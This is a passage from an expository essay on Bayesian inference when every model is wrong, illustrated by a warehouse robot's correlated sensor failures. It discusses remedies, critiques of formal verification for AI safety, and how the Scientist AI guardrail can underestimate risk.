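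A posterior always adds up to 100% over the theories in the class, so it only ranks them against each other. The engineer has to check their predictions against the record to discover that they are all wrong, and this works only if the record contains the relevant facts. If the manufacturer tested each sensor separately on a bench, the record would contain no joint failures to count.

### The closest theory

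When every theory is false, the posterior usually settles on the one closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is relative entropy, which statisticians also call the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ P_true(*z*) × ln(P_true(*z*) / P_theory(*z*))

The sum is over all possible observations *z*. It is zero if the theory gives every observation its true probability, and it grows as the theory's predictions get worse on average. Over *n* independent observations, the logarithm of the posterior odds between two theories changes by about *n* times the difference in their relative entropies, so the theory with the lower relative entropy eventually has the higher posterior probability. Among the third engineer's theories, the lowest relative entropy is 0.018 per step, when both failure rates are exactly 1%.

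Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved a general version of this for independent observations. They write P* for the closest theory (not for the truth, as Bengio and colleagues do) and ε_n for a distance that shrinks as the number of observations grows. Their theorem has two main conditions:

- The prior probability of theories almost as close to the truth as P* is at least e^(−*Ln*ε_n²), for some constant *L*.
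- The class is not too complex. At any distance from P* greater than ε_n, at most e^(*n*ε_n²) suitably chosen sets are enough to cover the theories around that distance.

The posterior probability of all theories further from P* than a fixed multiple of ε_n then goes to zero.

A wrong model can still answer some questions correctly. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that someone who wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still learn the correct curve through a set of data points. The third engineer likewise learns the correct failure rate of each sensor. She is wrong only about how often the sensors fail together, but that determines the risk.

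Relative entropy gives little weight to rare events, however harmful they are. Suppose the robot also records whether a pallet is in view, which happens in half of all steps, independently of the sensors. An engineer has two theories. Theory A describes the sensors perfectly, including the shared cause, but predicts a pallet in view in only 35% of steps. Theory B predicts the pallets perfectly but treats the sensors as independent. Theory A's small error about pallets gives it a relative entropy of 0.047, while theory B's fortyfold error about harm gives it only 0.018. After 10,000 steps, the posterior has almost certainly settled on theory B, and the estimated risk is 1%.

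The estimate can also be too high. The engineer who originally answered 9% considered two theories, one in which failures are independent and one in which a shared fault occurs in 1% of steps. Both are now false, but the shared-fault theory is closer to the truth, so her estimate would converge to 64% when the true risk is 40%.

### When the posterior doesn't settle

The posterior doesn't always concentrate around the theory closest to the true world. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which it fails to do so even though the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of that theory, so further assumptions are necessary.

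Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that Bayesian inference can fail in linear regression, one of the most common statistical models. The task is to predict a number from up to 50 inputs, of which only four matter. Every theory in the class is a linear formula plus random noise with the same spread at every data point. In the misspecified version, about half the data points are "easy", with all inputs and the output exactly zero, and the other points have extra noise to compensate. The class still contains the correct formula, and the theory in the class that is closest to the truth uses it.

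When the noise was constant, standard Bayesian inference performed very well. With the easy points, its squared error was about three times that of the best theory for about the first 100 data points. It put most of its posterior on formulas with too many inputs and predicted smaller errors than it made. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many inputs it would never recover. Grünwald and Langford had already proved that such permanent failure occurs in a more artificial problem.

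This happens because an average of several bad theories can give the data a higher probability than any single theory in the class. The posterior then stays spread over the bad theories. Their average assigns probabilities well to the data as a whole, but it can do badly at a particular task, such as predicting with a small squared error. Estimating harm is also a particular task, so good overall predictions don't guarantee good harm estimates. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their example to cause trouble, and they leave open how often real data behave like this.

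A confident posterior need not be close to the truth. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50%, and the only two theories considered, which start out equally likely, put it at 20% and 80%. The theories are equally wrong, yet after 100 observations there is a 37% chance that the posterior odds favour one of them by more than a million to one.

In uncountable classes, such as a continuous range of theories, the posterior can fail to converge to the truth even when the truth is in the class. Bengio and colleagues' convergence proof for the Bayesian oracle doesn't extend to such classes, because it assumes the true theory has a prior probability above zero, and a prior spread over a continuous range gives each individual theory a probability of zero. David Freedman in the 1960s, and Persi Diaconis and Freedman in 1986, constructed examples in which the prior gives positive probability to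 every neighbourhood of the truth and the posterior still doesn't converge to it.

This is mainly a danger for classes with infinitely many unknowns. If the class contains the truth and has only a few unknown numbers, such as the robot's failure rates, the posterior converges to the truth under fairly mild conditions. LawZero's causal models are computer programs, which are countable, so its class avoids the problem.

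### Remedies and what they cost

The table shows four remedies applied to the warehouse with the shared cause, where the true risk is 40%. The first row uses the third engineer's record. The second assumes she knows each sensor's failure rate but not how the failures are related. The last two keep her original class of theories.

| Remedy | What it is for | Resulting risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
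| A wider class of theories | Proofs and posteriors | About 40% | More data for the same precision |
| Nondeterminism or an ambiguity set | Mainly proofs | At most 63% | The limit is still 63% if the sensors are in fact independent |
| A set of priors | Posteriors | About 1% | A range of estimates instead of one |
| A tempered posterior | Posteriors | About 1% | Slower learning |

The engineer can widen the model class by treating the joint failure rate as a separate unknown. With a uniform prior on that rate, 50 joint failures in 10,000 steps give an estimated risk of 40%. If the sensors had been independent and had failed together once in those steps, the estimate would have been 2%, about twice the true risk. A proof can also use this class by covering every joint failure rate that fits the data, but it needs far more test steps than a proof that assumes independence.

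Widening the class is riskier if the truth remains outside it. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, adding more complicated theories did no harm when the class contained the truth but delayed recovery when it didn't. Guaranteeing the usual speed of learning when the truth is outside the class would generally require including every mixture of the theories in it. Grünwald and van Ommen call this impractical even for ordinary regression, where the noise could then be any mixture of normal distributions.

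**Nondeterminism and ambiguity sets.** The engineer can also leave open how the failures are related by using an ambiguity set. This is a set of probability distributions that a proof must cover, just as it covers every option in a nondeterministic model. If each sensor fails with probability 1% in each step, whatever happened before, the worst case is that they always fail together, which gives a 63% risk over 100 steps. If she can show that at most 60% of each sensor's failures coincide with the other's, the limit drops to 45%. If she wrongly assumes that at most 10% do, the proof gives 9.5%, which is too low.

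She could instead include every distribution within a certain relative entropy of the independent model. A value of 0.001 per step raises the limit from 1% to about 8%, because even a small relative entropy allows a large change in the probability of a rare event. To include the true distribution, she needs a value of about 0.018, which gives a limit of 44%. To choose that value, she needs some knowledge of how wrong the model might be.

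Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that people can't express as a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues say that handling both Knightian and Bayesian uncertainty is a key challenge for a world model. An ambiguity set represents Knightian uncertainty about the probabilities inside a model. To account for it in a posterior, the engineer can start with a set of priors, update each one, and report the whole range of harm estimates.

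The engineer with two theories gave the shared fault a prior of 20%, which led to an estimate of 9% after 50 clean steps. If she instead accepts any prior from 5% to 50%, her estimate becomes a range from 2.9% to 25%, and a cautious manager would use the 25%. But if she accepts priors up to 100%, the top of the range stays at 64% however much clean data she collects.

A set of priors covers doubt about how to weight the theories, but it doesn't make up for a missing one. In the shared-cause example, any reasonable prior over independent failure rates gives an estimate of 1%. The engineer could add a theory that leaves the relation between the failures open. If she gives it a probability of 10% and independence 90%, her estimate is at most 7.2%. However, the likelihood of 50 clean steps under the open theory can be anywhere from 61% to 100%, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine a single updated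 weight for that theory, and she has to choose an additional rule for updating it.

**Tempered posteriors.** Tempering weakens the effect of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the engineer never learns anything. In the example with probabilities of 20% and 80%, an η of 0.4 gives odds of 256 to one instead of a million to one, which is more appropriate for two equally bad theories.

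Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with a method called SafeBayes, which goes through the data in order and tests how well different values of η would have predicted each new point. It scores the theories individually because their average can look good when the theories are bad. In one experiment with 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4. In their main experiments, SafeBayes was far better than standard Bayesian inference when the class was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. A standard Bayesian method for choosing η failed badly.

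Tempering slows learning when the engineer's model class contains the true world. With η = 0.4, she would need about 24,700 clean steps instead of 9,900 to bring her average risk down to 1% under a uniform prior on the joint failure rate. Tempering also doesn't correct the third engineer's estimate. Her tempered likelihood still ignores joint failures, so the estimate still converges to 1%, only more slowly. Tempering can help a posterior find the theory in the class closest to the truth, but here even that theory gives the wrong risk.

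### Can anyone model the open world?

These remedies help only if someone thinks of the shared cause or leaves room for it. An experienced engineer might manage this in a warehouse, but critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone could do so for the most serious dangers.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its onboard software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. One analysis he cites attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so verification could remove at most that part of the risk.

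Dickson's second argument is about complexity. He says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed data about the body's initial state, and researchers at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain by 2024. Dickson thinks AI will help find proofs much sooner than it will help build models or collect such data. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

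A reply posted with Dickson's essay objects that he attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make any pathogen on a given list. The proof would have to cover the machine and the list, but not the human body. The reply is right about that example. Dickson is also wrong to suggest that guaranteed-safe AI generally promises a failure rate of zero, since its definition allows probabilistic limits. But he quotes a broader aim from the Dalrymple paper, which is to limit the risk that a given DNA sequence has harmful applications. A list of known pathogens is not enough for that aim, because a new one could be missing from it.

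Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring those facts from data and being suitably conservative about what remains unknown, but they don't work out how.

They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such plans are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is reasonable for deliberate plans but weaker for accidents. An AI system needs to predict only what matters to its own plan, so the robot can cause harm without having any model of dust, but a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong.

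Their most general answer is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, so if no adequate world model is possible, presumably no other method can ensure safety either. The premise is true, but some methods assume much less than others. Suppose the manager ignores the sensors and runs 100 trial routes with dummies in place of people. About 40 would end in a collision, which would reveal the true risk even if nobody had thought of a shared cause. She still has to assume that future routes will resemble the trials, but not that the sensors are independent. For rare catastrophes, however, she can't run enough trials, and a model may be the only option, though that doesn't make any particular model adequate.

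### Does the criticism apply to Scientist AI?

In their 2026 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues require only that the model class contain at least one correct causal model, meaning one that gives every statement its true probability. Nobody has to write that model down in advance. They defend this requirement by pointing to the size of the class, which includes theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and code. By the Church–Turing thesis, a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, so they expect the class to include every known scientific model.

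Dickson's objection that nobody can write an adequate model is therefore less damaging here. But the defence doesn't fully establish that the class contains the truth. Known scientific models are mostly approximations, so a class could contain all of them and still not contain the truth. The Church–Turing thesis is about what people and machines can calculate, and it doesn't imply that a program can give the exact probability of everything that happens. Such a large class might well contain theories very close to the truth, but a theory can be close in relative entropy and still give a very inaccurate probability of rare harm.

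A large class has a clear advantage when the data contain signs of a hazard. Suppose the correct theory of the shared cause takes 10 more bits to describe than the theory of independent sensors, so it starts out 1,024 times less probable. Each test step adds 0.018 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour, so it catches up after about 390 steps. Even with 100 extra bits, it would need only about 3,900 steps.

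Dickson's other objections also apply to the Bayesian approach, as problems of computation and data. A theory that simulates every cell in a body may be in the model class, but no computer can run it, so the neural network has to approximate its predictions. A Bayesian also has just as little data about the body's initial state. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that, in the limit, the data reveal as much about the correct causal model as all observable facts would. They acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

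Dickson would find it much more reasonable to use formal models for rough estimates than for guarantees. This seems to favour Scientist AI, which offers only an estimate, although a rough estimate is of little use for a guardrail with a threshold of one in a million.

The estimate can be badly wrong even when the model class contains the truth. If the manufacturer tested the sensors only on separate benches, the shared-cause theory and the independent theory predict the results equally well. The shared-cause theory, with its 10 extra bits, therefore remains 1,024 times less probable however long the tests last. The 2026 guardrail uses the average risk across theories, so it estimates 1.03% when the true risk is 40%. A guardrail that used the highest risk among plausible theories would give 40%, provided that it kept theories with a posterior probability as low as 0.1%.
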